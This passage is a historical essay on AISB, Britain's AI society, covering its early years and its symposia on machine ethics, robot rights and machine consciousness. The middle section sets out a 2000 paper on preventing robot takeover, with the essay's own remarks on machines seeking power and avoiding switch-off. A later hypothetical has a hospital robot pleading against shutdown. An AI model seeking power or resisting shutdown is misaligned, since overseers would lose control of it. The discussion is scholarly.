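# AISB, Britain's learned society for artificial intelligence, and its symposia on machine ethics and machine consciousness

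## From study group to learned society, 1964 to 1999

AISB is a British learned society, a membership body that exists to advance a field of study. Its initials stand for Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour. It began in 1964 as a study group of the British Computer Society and became independent in 1974. Its members come from universities and industry, and it covers cognitive science as well as computing. Its main event is a convention, held in most years, with small symposia running side by side at one university. Researchers propose and run the symposia.

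From 2000 onwards, some AISB symposia dealt with robots taking over, conscious machines, and whether a machine could have moral duties or be owed any. Much earlier, I. J. Good, who wrote the best-known early argument about runaway machine intelligence, sat on AISB's first committee. It is much easier to establish that these things happened than whether they influenced later debate.

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how machines could themselves behave ethically. Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, sell and use robots and AI. Machine consciousness is research that models consciousness in machines or tries to build conscious machines. A moral agent is something that others can properly hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is something to which others owe moral duties for its own sake. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is only a moral patient.

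### A study group with ten pounds

In September 1964 a one-day "Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour" took place at the Northampton College of Advanced Technology in London, later City University. According to Eduardo Alonso's *The Early Days of the AISB* (2024), the computer scientist Robin Milner most likely organised it. Much of the story of the early years rests on that short paper. Alonso was AISB's vice-chair from 2003 to 2006 and had access to the society's papers, but says he is "by no means a professional historian".

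On 26 October Max Clowes, a psychologist, wrote to the British Computer Society (BCS) proposing a study group to arrange meetings and circulate a newsletter. The BCS replied favourably on 20 November. The five members of the steering committee were the psychologist Donald Broadbent, the statistician Good, the AI researcher Donald Michie, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, and Clowes as secretary and "dogsbody". Clowes also gave the group its mocking nickname, "A is B".

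The catalogue entry for Strachey's surviving papers, Bodleian Libraries' *Study Group on Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (A is B)*, gives the same symposium and committee, and adds that Rod Burstall took over as secretary in December 1965. It also mentions a small grant from the BCS. Alonso puts the grant at £10 and the members' subscription at ten shillings.

By then Good had finished the paper for which people who study AI risk remember him, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a machine better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever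 needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In the same few paragraphs Good asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent one once it became obsolete. One of AISB's founders had thus raised, in a single paper, both concerns that its symposia took up decades later: what machines might do to people and what people might owe to machines. No record has surfaced of AISB discussing what he wrote about either, and Alonso's history mentions him only once, as a committee member. Nor was AISB the source of the paper's ideas, since Good gave the talks behind it in the United States in October 1962 and January 1963, and completed the text in May 1964, four months before the London symposium. This is a guess, but members may well have discussed the paper among themselves, since they planned their 1967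 meeting for the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton, one of the two addresses Good printed on it.

The group did discuss money in its early letters. In November 1966 Burstall, who was organising the Chilton meeting, complained to Strachey that the BCS treated symposia as fund-raising events and had been charging five to seven guineas for admission, more than ten times the group's own subscription. Strachey found the attitude "quite deplorable" and wrote, "I should be in favour of severing all connection with them," which the group did eight years later.

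The first membership list, dated 1 May 1965, had 60 names, and Alonso stresses how mixed they were. Some members worked in industry, at the electronics firm Elliott Brothers and at IBM. Others gave the Ministry of Aviation, the Middle East Command, the Bank of England or the BBC as their employer. Psychologists were prominent. Two of the five committee members were psychologists, the group wanted members of the Experimental Psychology Society to have free access to its meetings and newsletter, and the Medical Research Council took an active part in the 1960s. Alonso thinks this prominence faded, with AISB over the years "becoming more AI and less SB". The early breadth still matters to what came later, because the presence of philosophers and psychologists needed no explanation in a society with "simulation of behaviour" in its name.

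### The Lighthill report and the "AI winter"

By 1972 the Science Research Council, the public body that funded much of British science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outside opinion. It asked Sir James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, who had never worked in AI. He spent two months on his report, *Artificial Intelligence*. It is dated July 1972, and the council published it in 1973.

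Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or infer chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which Lighthill identified with building robots, meaning general-purpose devices that mimic human abilities without doing any useful job. He credited A and C with some respectable achievements, but he thought B was failing, and without B he saw no reason to treat the other two as a single field called AI.

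His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways of combining the items in a program's store of knowledge grows explosively as the store gets larger, so a method that works on a table-top of coloured blocks can fail on anything bigger. Lighthill thought the successful programs worked because people had loaded them with detailed knowledge of one narrow domain. A program able to solve problems across a wide field "seems as remote as ever", he wrote. He also quoted letters from unnamed "able and respected scientists" suggesting that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He included these among the "wild predictions" that he said readers should compare with past performance. This is the closest the report comes to Good's subject, which it raises only to discredit. Lighthill's list of people whose written or spoken comments he had drawn on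 includes all five members of AISB's first committee, with Good appearing as "J. Good".

The report was less independent than it looked. The historian Jon Agar reinterpreted the episode in *What is science for?* (2020). Drawing on his work, the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says the council gave Lighthill "quite a strong steer" about what it expected him to find.

AISB's members answered in their July 1973 newsletter with a spoof by "Sir Gorgam Darkvale", a professor of divinity reporting on the state of applied mathematics, and a serious reply by the AI researcher Pat Hayes. Alonso thinks both should be mandatory reading on any AI course.

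Alonso argues that Britain's first "AI winter" was "rather mild". Histories of AI usually describe it as a collapse in funding and interest that began with the Lighthill report, but Alonso lists evidence of continued activity. A Science Research Council panel recommended in 1972 that Britain should have at least one more major centre for machine intelligence, and the council set up a standing AI panel in 1974. Edinburgh and Sussex launched the first AI courses in 1974–75. In 1976 the council backed a computer network linking Edinburgh, Manchester and two national laboratories, and in 1977 it formed a group to advise on AI software, chaired by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Edinburgh staff, including Michie, continued to win grants, and AISB survived and grew.

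This is decent evidence against a total freeze, but it is uneven. The 1972 recommendation came before the report was public, so it cannot show how the council behaved afterwards. Several of the other items are committees, which cost little. Alonso gives no totals for grants before and after 1973, which would settle the matter. AISB's survival is also weak evidence, since the group had never depended on research money. In January 1973 one member reported "about – £5 in the kitty". Alonso also reports that in 1982 two Cambridge academics whom Lighthill had consulted, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, backed a large new government computing programme by arguing that Lighthill had been right in 1973 but would now be wrong. The money for AI then came under a new name, "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems", which suggests that the field had been through a bad few years. "Mild" seems fair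 for teaching and for the society, but the question remains open for research funding.

### The 1974 constitution and the claim to be oldest

Michie had been pressing since early 1972 for the study group to become a proper learned society. Clowes was gloomier, and wrote in January 1973 that the long-term view of AISB was "hanging by a thread". At a committee meeting on 11 April 1973, Michie said that such a society needed a formal constitution with democratic safeguards, such as rotating the committee. New members should have to be proposed by an existing member, and the society should be a legal entity rather than a group of individuals. He argued that both outsiders and members would then take it more seriously.

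The committee asked Michie and Bernard Meltzer, then chair, to prepare a draft constitution. Members received it in the July 1974 newsletter and approved it in October with one vote against. A revision in 1977 dealt with charitable status. The constitution's aims are to promote the study of AI, simulation of behaviour and the design of intelligent systems, to help people in those fields work together, and to hold meetings and spread knowledge. Ethics is not among them, so the later symposia on the subject came from the people who proposed them.

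AISB now calls itself "the world's oldest AI society" in *Who are we?*. Alonso makes the same claim and supports it with the founding dates of other AI organisations: SIGART, the AI special interest group of the American Association for Computing Machinery (1966); the corporation behind IJCAI, the main international AI conference (1969); AAAI, the American AI society (1979); and the European coordinating committee (1982).

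Whether AISB is the oldest AI society depends on whether its founding is dated to 1964 or 1974. Counting from 1964, it is older than all four rivals. It was then only a study group inside the BCS, but SIGART was also a group inside a larger body, so the comparison is fair. Counting from 1974, when AISB became independent, SIGART and IJCAI are both older, but neither was an independent membership society. Among such societies, AISB is five years older than AAAI. The claim is therefore true when similar bodies are compared, but the list of rivals is short and mostly American, and Alonso does not show that there was no earlier society elsewhere. In 2003 the society's magazine, the *AISB Quarterly*, said only that it was "one of the oldest". *AISB*, a members' page from EurAI, the European association for AI, describes the society as the first *national* society for AI and cognitive science,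 which is probably the safest version of the claim.

### Newsletter, Quarterly and journal

The newsletter that Clowes promised the BCS became the society's longest-running product. Clowes edited it first, and Burstall and Jim Doran took over with the third issue in April 1966. In 1969 it became the "European AISB Newsletter" under Hayes, and was produced in Uppsala and distributed from Edinburgh. It was short of material from the start, and in April 1969 Hayes told members that the editor had received only one contribution. Two editors renamed it the "Bulletin" in late 1972 and soon suggested merging it with SIGART's newsletter. Clowes called the proposal "appalling", and by July 1973 the newsletter had its old title back, with Alan Bundy and M. Liardet in charge. It became the *AISB Quarterly* in 1977 under Tim O'Shea.

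The *Quarterly* was a members' magazine, with short research reports, book reviews, committee news and a lot of humour. Its best-loved contributor was the fictional Father Aloysius Hacker, whose spoof guides taught young researchers how to baffle an audience or inflate a journal's citation count. The magazine printed a notice that articles did not necessarily reflect AISB's official position, so they are uncertain evidence of what the society thought. The chair's reports are a closer guide to its views. In the summer 2005 *AISB Quarterly*, John Barnden told members about a letter to *New Scientist*, sent after consulting the committee and fellows. It welcomed a public debate on the ethics of AI and said that, for the time being, any problems came from deficiencies in people and not from "the evil machinations" of programs. The *Quarterly* has since closed. AISB's *Quarterly Issues* has the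 available back issues and directs members to an online successor, *Discussions*.

AISB also helped to launch the research journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1970, with Meltzer as its first editor-in-chief. The society's own research journal, the *AISB Journal*, first appeared in 2001 and did not last. Alonso, Colton and colleagues (2001) recall in *Editorial* that Geraint Wiggins, then the society's chair, had suggested splitting it off from the *Quarterly*. The first issue collected papers on software agents from that year's convention. The journal appeared twice a year, and at least two referees read each submission anonymously. Blay Whitby, a philosopher at Sussex, represented the journal on the society's committee in 2003, and by 2005 Alonso and Wiggins were its managing editors.

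It is unclear when the journal ended. The society later gave the journal's dates as 2001 to 2005, but the spring 2007 *AISB Quarterly* still listed Wiggins as the journal's managing editor and offered the journal as a membership benefit. Perhaps issues had stopped and the *Quarterly* had not updated its listings. From 2014 AISB associated itself with an existing journal, *Connection Science*, instead of reviving its own.

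The proceedings are an important source for the symposia, but AISB's online list of them, *Convention Proceedings*, has large gaps. It has volumes for the conferences of 1974, 1976, 1978 and 1980, then nothing until 2000. It also lacks 2001, 2018 and 2021, and marks 2014 as "not available". The twenty-year gap limits what anyone can say about the society's early interest in ethics or risk, because papers on those subjects from that period would not appear in the list.

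### From Brighton to the symposium model

In its first decade AISB held one-day meetings and summer schools. A meeting in January 1974, during a power crisis and a railway dispute, drew about thirty people to a cold lecture theatre. Keith Oatley and Margaret Boden organised the first full conference, held in Brighton later that year.

Boden (1936–2025) was a philosopher and psychologist who had also studied medical sciences. At the University of Sussex she helped to build what Robohub's *Margaret Boden* describes as the world's first academic programme in cognitive science. *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) made her name. *The Creative Mind* (1990) applied the study of computers to human creativity, and *Mind as Machine* (2006) is a history of cognitive science that the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden* praises for covering every part of the field.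 In AISB she was a conference organiser, then one of nine fellows listed in 2003, and she also reviewed for the *Quarterly*. She died on 18 July 2025. Sussex held a day of talks in her memory on 30 June 2026, the day before that year's AISB convention on the same campus, and convention delegates could attend free. The programme in the University of Sussex's *Celebrating Margaret Boden* included video contributions from Whitby and the philosopher Steve Torrance, and a closing panel with Joanna Bryson, Ron Chrisley and Anil Seth among its members. Several of these people also appear in the AISB debates on machine ethics and consciousness.

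After Brighton the conference went to Edinburgh in 1976, Hamburg in 1978 and Amsterdam in 1980. These were in effect European meetings. AISB had agreed in 1969 to act as a kind of European society until other countries formed their own, and by the late 1970s they had. In October 1979 Wolfgang Bibel of Munich proposed a separate European association, arguing that most people regarded AISB as British. Hayes thought this "a disastrous mistake" and pointed out that all of Europe produced less AI research than Stanford. Bibel's side won, and the European coordinating committee started in 1982 with AISB as a member. From 1983 the AISB conference alternated with the European one, ECAI. Both fell in 1996, and the two met jointly in Brighton in 1998 before separating permanently.

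AISB was also losing people in Britain. Roboticists formed their own association in 1977, psychologists drifted to the new Cognitive Science Society from 1979, and Michie founded a rival group on expert systems inside the BCS, the body AISB had left. AISB was now a small society without a speciality, so a convention of many small meetings suited it. The list in AISB's *Past Conventions* begins with the 1999 convention in Edinburgh, on creativity, and AISB held one every year from then until 2019.

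Volunteers run the conventions. An organiser at the host university picks a broad theme, invites the plenary speakers and looks after the money and the rooms, while the organisers of the individual symposia handle nearly everything else. The theme of the 2000 convention at Birmingham was "Time for AI and Society". In their call for symposium proposals, the convention's organisers, Barnden and Mark Lee, described the possible impact of AI on society as "an important topic of study". They wanted up to ten symposia, by default two days each, and would consider proposals from anywhere in the world on any part of AI or cognitive science.

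Lee's *AISB'00 Call for Symposium Proposals* (1999) asked for proposals by plain-text email, each with a title, an abstract of up to 200 words, a case for support of up to 1,000 words, and the names of at least four people willing to serve on a programme committee, preferably from four institutions. Barnden and Lee warned that they would delete anything over the word limits before reading. Proposals were due on 15 October 1999, and proposers would have an answer two weeks later. The AISB committee would help to choose. Each successful chair was then to issue a call for papers, have extended abstracts refereed by the end of January, collect full papers by 12 March for a volume ready at the event, and hold the symposium in the week of 17 April. (The society's own list puts the convention in March, but the call was written at the time.) The organisers hoped that each chair would later turn the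 best of the symposium into a book or a special issue of a journal.

Someone with four willing colleagues and a thousand-word proposal could get a new subject onto the programme of a national AI society in six months. The society's committee judged the topic, while the symposium's chair and the chair's recruits judged the papers, at first on abstracts alone. This system was good at giving unfashionable questions a hearing but less good at guaranteeing quality, and a place on the programme did not mean that AISB endorsed anything said there. The published proceedings for 2000 cover seven symposia, most of them on expected subjects such as bioinformatics, planning or legal reasoning, and one titled "Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and (Quasi-)Human Rights".

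## Robot takeover, robot rights and machine consciousness, 2000 to 2011

John Barnden, one of the two organisers of the Birmingham convention, edited the proceedings of the ethics symposium. Lee's April date for the convention is probably right, since Aaron Sloman also gave 17 to 20 April in the November 1999 call for another symposium, AISB's *How to Design a Functioning Mind*. The web version of a paper on robot takeover supports the March date in AISB's list, because it was generated on 28 March and already contains a reply to concerns raised at the paper's original presentation. But the authors may well have presented the paper elsewhere first, and the March deadline for full papers would have left little time to print proceedings for a meeting that month.

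*How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, by Blay Whitby and Kane Oliver (2000), is linked to the AISB convention by the name of its source file, "BlayAISB00". It probably belonged to the ethics symposium, although the text doesn't mention a symposium.

### Whitby and Oliver on robot takeover

In the late 1990s the roboticist Kevin Warwick and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis seriously predicted that intelligent machines would dominate humanity. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, made similar technical forecasts but was more cheerful about them. Whitby and Oliver thought that journalists reported such predictions too often and too sensationally, and that people were using them to argue for legal limits on AI research. But they also thought it was a mistake to dismiss the predictions as absurd.

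Whitby and Oliver described three things that "domination" could mean. Under tyranny, machines rule people against their will. Under "cultural reliance", people hand over power more or less willingly because it makes life more comfortable, a temptation Whitby had earlier called the "warm electric blanket". Under co-evolution, people and machines change together until people depend on machines so heavily that it might be called domination. They concentrated on tyranny because that was what Warwick and de Garis predicted.

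They also distinguished being overtaken by machines from being taken over by them. Machines could surpass people on every measure and then keep to themselves. They thought anyone who minded that was only worrying about human superiority.

Whitby and Oliver argued that robot tyranny was at least possible, because nobody could rule out a technical breakthrough. The best objection they knew came from the social scientist Perri 6, who held that machines would need vast knowledge of the world, good judgement and the ability to act together before they could seize power. In his view, they could gain the judgement and the ability to cooperate only by becoming "machine persons" who took a full part in human society, and their rise would then look like the ordinary, legitimate way people gain power. Whitby and Oliver called this a powerful argument but not proof that a takeover was impossible, since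 knowledge can be hard to acquire and still be within reach. They also pointed to experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. These experiments suggested that some moral behaviour is rational, so programmers could build it into machines that took no part in human culture.

Warwick held that superior intelligence was enough to bring power. Whitby and Oliver replied that the cleverest and best-informed people do not rule human societies and never have. They put more weight on motive. Writers on takeover assumed that machines able to dominate people would want to, but they might only have been projecting human motives onto machines. Gaining power would take the machines a great deal of effort, and it was hard to see why they would bother. A malicious person could program machines to want power,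 but that would be the old, separate problem of human malice.

Whitby and Oliver proposed preventing a takeover as one would a crime, by denying the machines motive, means and opportunity. They listed failsafes, "buddy systems", ethical programming and, perhaps most important, people as the final arbiters of decisions. Because they expected these measures to fail sometimes, they also warned that takeover becomes much likelier if intelligent devices are everywhere, and said the public should look hard at any government order that gives every citizen a particular relationship to a technology. They added, mischievously, that the best way to have technology always with you was to have it implanted, like Warwick. Some people had objected that ubiquitous technology, such as the electric motors in every home, is already here and harmless. Whitby and Oliver answered that devices which run software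 and communicate with each other are different, because what they do can spread at a "gallop". In a closing comparison with chess, they added that people should connect machines to the world only with good reason and confidence, never let the contest come down to one type of intelligence, and give the machines no need or desire to play.

These arguments show that a robot takeover is not "inevitable" much better than they show that it is "not probable". Whitby and Oliver declined to estimate how likely the technology was, so their case for improbability rests on the machines' lack of motive and on people's good sense. The point about motive is weaker than they thought. A machine with no urge to dominate could still seek power if it helped with some other goal, and most long tasks go better with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. This is now a standard argument in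 AI safety, and the paper does not answer it. Nor does the paper discuss Good's intelligence explosion. Its remark about who rules societies compares people only with other people, who span a narrow range of intelligence, and a comparison of people with chimpanzees would have supported Warwick's case better.

Whitby and Oliver thought people would have to make a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices before any of the three kinds of domination came about, and they saw no reason why those in power would not adopt the safeguards. This is plausible for tyranny, but cultural reliance needs no clear mistake, since each step can be sensible for the person taking it. They assumed that if people could avoid tyranny, they could very probably avoid the other two. But tyranny is the easiest of the three to recognise and resist, so avoiding it does not seem to show that people could avoid the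 others. They also did not account for competition, in which a company that keeps people as final arbiters may lose to one that does not. They were concerned about government edicts, but people bought networked devices by choice.

Whitby and Oliver called the technology "clearly very distant". That was fair in 2000 but is no longer true in 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

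### Bryson's Humanoid Agent-builders League

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson was less worried about machines taking over than about people caring for machines that did not need it. In *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, Bryson (2000) described working in 1993 and 1994 on Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cog was then a pile of aluminium and motors that did not work and had no plug, but strangers, many of them doctoral students at Harvard and MIT, kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug it.

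She proposed a professional league on the model of the magicians' societies, which hold their members to a code and teach the public how magic deceives. Members would make three pledges:

- Honesty: they would never persuade customers that a machine's needs matter as much as those of people or animals. Labels would state that any apparent joy or suffering was a device made for the customer's benefit, and in products for the emotionally immature the characters would give the disclaimer themselves.
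- Serenity: since customers would grow attached anyway, any agent that learned or developed would come with a way to save its state, the "right to autosave".
- Selflessness: they would never build an artificial life form that could suffer, have political ambitions or have good reason to fear death. They would also make sure that a culturally valuable agent could be recreated, so that nobody had to choose between saving it and saving a person or an animal.

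One reviewer took the proposal for a joke, perhaps partly because it shared its initials with the murderous computer in the film *2001*. Bryson admitted to having fun, but her reasoning was serious. People evolved to feel devotion towards others who need it, and companies can make money by building machines that trigger the feeling. Time is limited, so people who spend it on machines have less to give to each other. Two years earlier, in *Just Another Artifact*, Bryson and Kime had traced both the fear of AI and the overvaluing of it to the same mistake, identifying with the machine. Some people picture a robot as a very talented person and expect it to bully the less talented, while others want it as a child and heir.

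She rejected consciousness as a test of what people owe to machines, calling it the "worst metric" available because nobody knew what the word meant. If it meant being able to recall one's past, she had already programmed a conscious robot, which remembered its past locations and battery levels, and she felt no duty to save it. She preferred a measure from research on pigs, which looked for lasting damage to behaviour from bad housing. Animals can be harmed in this way, but she saw no reason to build a machine that could be.

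The third pledge is the weakest, because it requires builders to know which designs could suffer. A machine that learns from its treatment might become vulnerable to lasting damage without anyone intending it. The League would also have been voluntary, and by Bryson's own account the market rewards the opposite behaviour. She hoped enough developers would follow the code that an informed public could police the rest.

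Bryson was closer to Whitby and Oliver on takeover, because she thought it unlikely. But it disturbed her that some of the most gifted people in AI dismissed it with "It could never happen" and gave no reasons. She compared them with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who built their bombs before petitioning against dropping them on cities. She wrote that once someone else owns a thing, it is too late to start controlling its use. Her point is a better guide to when people make their mistakes than anything in the takeover paper. Whitby reprinted her abstract in the *AISB Quarterly* that year, so he evidently thought the League worth advertising.

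### Sloman and the functioning mind

Sloman's symposium at the same convention took an engineering approach to machines. He was by then at Birmingham, and was one of four invited plenary speakers, with Alan Bundy, Geoffrey Hinton and Marvin Minsky. In his call he complained that AI researchers studied vision, language or planning without asking how the parts would fit together in a whole mind, and that psychology was just as fragmented. He invited anyone who could help connect this work, including biologists and students of animal behaviour. Philosophers could also take part, but he wrote that papers "presenting familiar arguments to prove that the task is impossible" were "not particularly welcome".

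Sloman and Ron Chrisley set out a view of consciousness in a 2003 paper, *Virtual Machines and Consciousness*. A virtual machine is one that exists in software. A chess program, for example, has threats and plans that make things happen, though nobody would find them by looking at the computer's circuits. On this view, a mind is a virtual machine running on a brain, and understanding consciousness means working out what such a machine must contain. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, "qualia". Sloman and Chrisley suggested that explaining why a system would find it useful to think of itself as having qualia might explain much of what it is to have them.

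### Four kinds of machine consciousness

Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, all affiliated with Sussex, ran a two-day symposium on machine consciousness at the 2005 convention in Hertfordshire, on 12 and 13 April. AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005) contains thirteen papers and an overview by the three organisers. They counted six earlier meetings on the subject since 2001, from Cold Spring Harbor to Antwerp.

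The contributors were not all trying to do the same thing. David Gamez, one of them, later sorted out the confusion. Gamez (2007), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, divided the field into four:

- MC1: machines with the outward behaviour that goes with consciousness. A huge lookup table would do, if it produced the right responses.
- MC2: machines with the mental abilities that go with consciousness, such as imagination, emotion or a model of the self.
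- MC3: machines with an architecture that someone claims is a cause or correlate of human consciousness.
- MC4: machines that are phenomenally conscious, meaning that they actually feel something.

One project can belong to several of these categories, but belonging to the others does not guarantee MC4. As Gamez put it, a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. The division also shows which objections apply to which categories. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. His argument, if it works, counts against MC4 but not the other categories. Hubert Dreyfus's claims about what computers cannot do mainly concern MC1.

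A paper by Jon Stening, Henrik Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke is a clear example of MC2. Several contributors treated imagination as a kind of prediction. A robot predicts what its sensors would register if it made a certain movement, then uses that prediction as the input for its next one, and so runs through a sequence of actions without moving. Stening and his colleagues had their robot do this with abstract categories instead of raw sensor readings. They then converted the categories back into movements and distances to see what kind of world the robot was imagining. A robot with only three categories imagined a space that was very unlike the one people perceive but matched the one the robot itself perceived.

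Murray Shanahan's paper belongs to both MC2 and MC3. He linked a system that reacts immediately to a second system that rehearses possible actions and adjusts how strongly the first favours each. He based this design on features of mammalian brains. He regarded literally conscious machines as science fiction, so he was not attempting MC4.

Tatsuya Nomura, Koichi Takaishi and Tatsunori Hashido used "machine consciousness" so loosely that their paper barely reaches MC1. They were interested in what happens when psychotherapy clients believe a program is conscious, so they counted even a very simple chatbot. They warned that clients might feel obliged to manage their emotions for the machine's benefit, which would add to their burden. This worry is close to Bryson's and applies even without progress in machine consciousness.

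### Torrance against "thin" experience

Torrance's subject was MC4. At the 2000 ethics symposium he had given a paper, *Towards an Ethics for Epersons*, which Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance cited in 2005 for the view that a truly conscious machine could feel enjoyment and suffering, and so would have a moral claim on people. In Hertfordshire he asked what such a machine would have to be.

Torrance's *Thin Phenomenality and Machine Consciousness* began with the familiar objection that, for any list of functions that supposedly add up to consciousness, it seems possible to imagine something that performs them all and feels nothing. In the philosopher Ned Block's version, the people of a vast nation together carry out the computations of a mind. Each person is conscious, but it is hard to believe that the nation has a further experience of its own. Torrance found that researchers usually replied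 in one of three ways. Some denied that "feel" was a coherent idea, some redescribed it as a kind of information processing, and the rest set it aside and worked on what consciousness does.

He thought the critics and all three groups of defenders made the same mistake. They pictured experience as an extra layer, like the shine on a patent leather shoe, that one could imagine removing without otherwise changing the shoe. If experience is that "thin", the critics can always imagine it missing and the defenders can always dismiss it, so neither side can convince the other.

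Torrance proposed instead a "thick" idea, in which feeling is part of being a living body with its own purposes, in surroundings and among others. He drew on the "enactive" school, which is based partly on the biological theory of autopoiesis, the process by which an organism keeps remaking itself and maintaining a boundary with its environment. If feeling belongs to that whole, it is hard to describe coherently a case where everything is present except the feeling. A conscious machine also becomes a much more distant prospect, because it would need to be something like an artificial organism. Torrance compared existing work to hunting for lost car keys under a streetlamp in the wrong town.

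A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, can agree that experience cannot be separated from the rest of the system, but hold that it depends on how the system is organised, not on whether it is alive. Sloman and Chrisley had suggested that a "zombie", a double that feels nothing, seems possible only because the present concept of consciousness is so crude. As people build and live with machines of the right architecture, the concept may change until they see that anything with that architecture must be aware.

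The functionalist seems to have a slightly stronger argument. Torrance shows that the zombie argument depends on a particular picture of experience, but he does not show that an account based on life should replace it. Defining feeling as inseparable from a living body settles little, and he conceded that he had no decisive refutation, only the hope that zombie arguments would lose their appeal. But the functionalist reply is also a prediction. If people come to talk about machines differently after years of living with them, that change could equally be the mistake that Bryson's League was meant to prevent.

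Gamez doubted that any experiment could show whether a machine was conscious. If surgeons replaced the part of a patient's brain that processes movement with a chip that did the same job, the patient would go on reporting movement whether or not they still experienced it. In his 2005 paper he therefore proposed ranking machines by their likeness to a human brain, provided that they could pass for human for seventy years. A machine that ran at about the brain's speed scored 1.0, one ten times faster or slower scored 0.55, and one more than a hundred times faster or slower scored 0.1. He scored size and the similarity of the inner workings in much the same way. He admitted that the numbers were arbitrary. The scale really measures how readily people would believe that a machine was conscious, and it is hard to see why a larger machine should feel less. He wanted a scale because researchers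 might be causing pain without knowing it.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already gone further and concluded that serious researchers should ban any attempt that even risked creating a machine able to suffer. Torrance thought this somewhat extreme but worth considering. He and his co-organisers objected in their overview that children will suffer too, and nobody thinks it wrong to have them. Metzinger took machine consciousness seriously, but his ban is nearly the same as Bryson's third pledge, which came from refusing to do so.

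### Bristol and York

In 2007 Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance edited a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on machine consciousness. The field was small, and Igor Aleksander, Susan Stuart and Ziemke wrote for both this issue and the Hertfordshire volume. Aleksander, Awret and colleagues explain in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* that the editors had the issue's contributors review a rival collection for it.

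It is less clear whether the 2006 convention, held at Bristol from 3 to 6 April, included a separate machine consciousness symposium. A notice from that February advertised a two-day symposium called *Architecture of Brain and Mind*, supported by euCognition, a network funded by the European Commission. Sloman contributed a paper with Nick Hawes and Jeremy Wyatt on how to ask scientific questions about architectures. That continued his 2000 project, but the symposium's title did not mention consciousness. Gamez's list of machine consciousness meetings includes Lesvos for 2006 but not Bristol, though this omission does not rule out a separate symposium there.

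The 2011 symposium in York is much better documented. The same three organisers ran it on 6 and 7 April as *Machine Consciousness 2011: Self, Integration and Explanation*. The call for papers invited work on self-models, the difference between functional and phenomenal consciousness, and ethics. One participant recalled in *Impressions and Links* that Aleksander had compared unease about the term "machine consciousness" with earlier unease about "computer memory". Aleksander said that in the 1960s and 1970s anyone who wanted a grant wrote "storage" instead of "memory".

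Bryson was there too, with a more constructive account of consciousness, a concept she had dismissed in 2000. *A role for consciousness in action selection* (Bryson, 2011) tied it to learning. She argued that engineers could build such a system into a machine, but that the machine would need it only if it had to learn and could not learn fast enough to keep up with changes in its surroundings. She still treated what people owe to AI as a separate question, which she, Torrance and Whitby took up again at the following year's congress.

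## The Turing centenary congress and "The Machine Question", 2012

In 2012 AISB combined its convention with the annual conference of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). The AISB/IACAP World Congress took place at the University of Birmingham from 2 to 6 July, as part of a year of events for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Turing's 1950 "imitation game", in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, had given AI and philosophy a shared problem. In the *Call* for one of the symposia, the two societies hoped for "a particularly rich interchange" between the fields.

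The congress kept AISB's usual format, with six invited plenary talks and everything else in symposia. When AISB/IACAP invited symposium proposals, they had already secured four plenary speakers: Aaron Sloman, the philosophers Colin Allen and Luciano Floridi, and Stephen Wolfram, head of the software company Wolfram Research. An ethics track had three symposia: one on moral cognition and theory of mind, one on responsible research and innovation in AI, and "The Machine Question: AI, Ethics and Moral Responsibility". The track's keynote speakers were Susan and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist who worked together on machine ethics. They spoke during the Machine Question symposium about the relationship between ethics and autonomous machines.

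David Gunkel, Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance organised the Machine Question symposium, which ran on 3 and 4 July, and edited its proceedings, *The Machine Question* (2012). Gunkel, who taught communication at Northern Illinois University, had met Bryson in 1986, when they lived in the same Chicago apartment building. Two decades later they were on opposite sides of the debate about machines and morality. The organisers asked what moral claim an intelligent or autonomous machine might have, whether and on what grounds it could be a moral agent or patient, and what it would mean to act on such a claim. The volume contains thirteen papers and four posters.

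A hypothetical case shows how the answers differ. A hospital robot has spent months helping an elderly patient wash and eat, and keeping her company. The hospital is replacing it. As a technician reaches to switch it off, the robot says it is suffering and asks him to stop.

### Basl on interests that people may ignore

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, the philosopher John Basl held that moral standing depends on a being's capacities, not its material, so a machine with a mind like a human one would be people's moral equal. He thought that leaving a mind in the dark does not wrong it if it sees colours but has no feelings about them. Likewise, causing the raw sensation of pain does not wrong a being that does not mind it. In his view, a being has psychological interests only if it is capable of attitudes towards its experiences, such as wanting them to stop.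 As a precaution, he allowed that having certain concepts might also be enough.

People attribute such attitudes to each other and to animals because of shared ancestry, similar bodies and similar behaviour. A computer shares neither their ancestry nor their physiology, and in Basl's view it complains only if someone has enabled it to. The plea is still poor evidence in 2026, but now because chatbots learn to produce complaints from human writing, without programmers having to write them.

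Basl also argued that people who have no evidence about a machine's attitudes have no duty to consider its interests, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They cannot tell whether the machine enjoys following its program or hates it, so they cannot take its interests into account.

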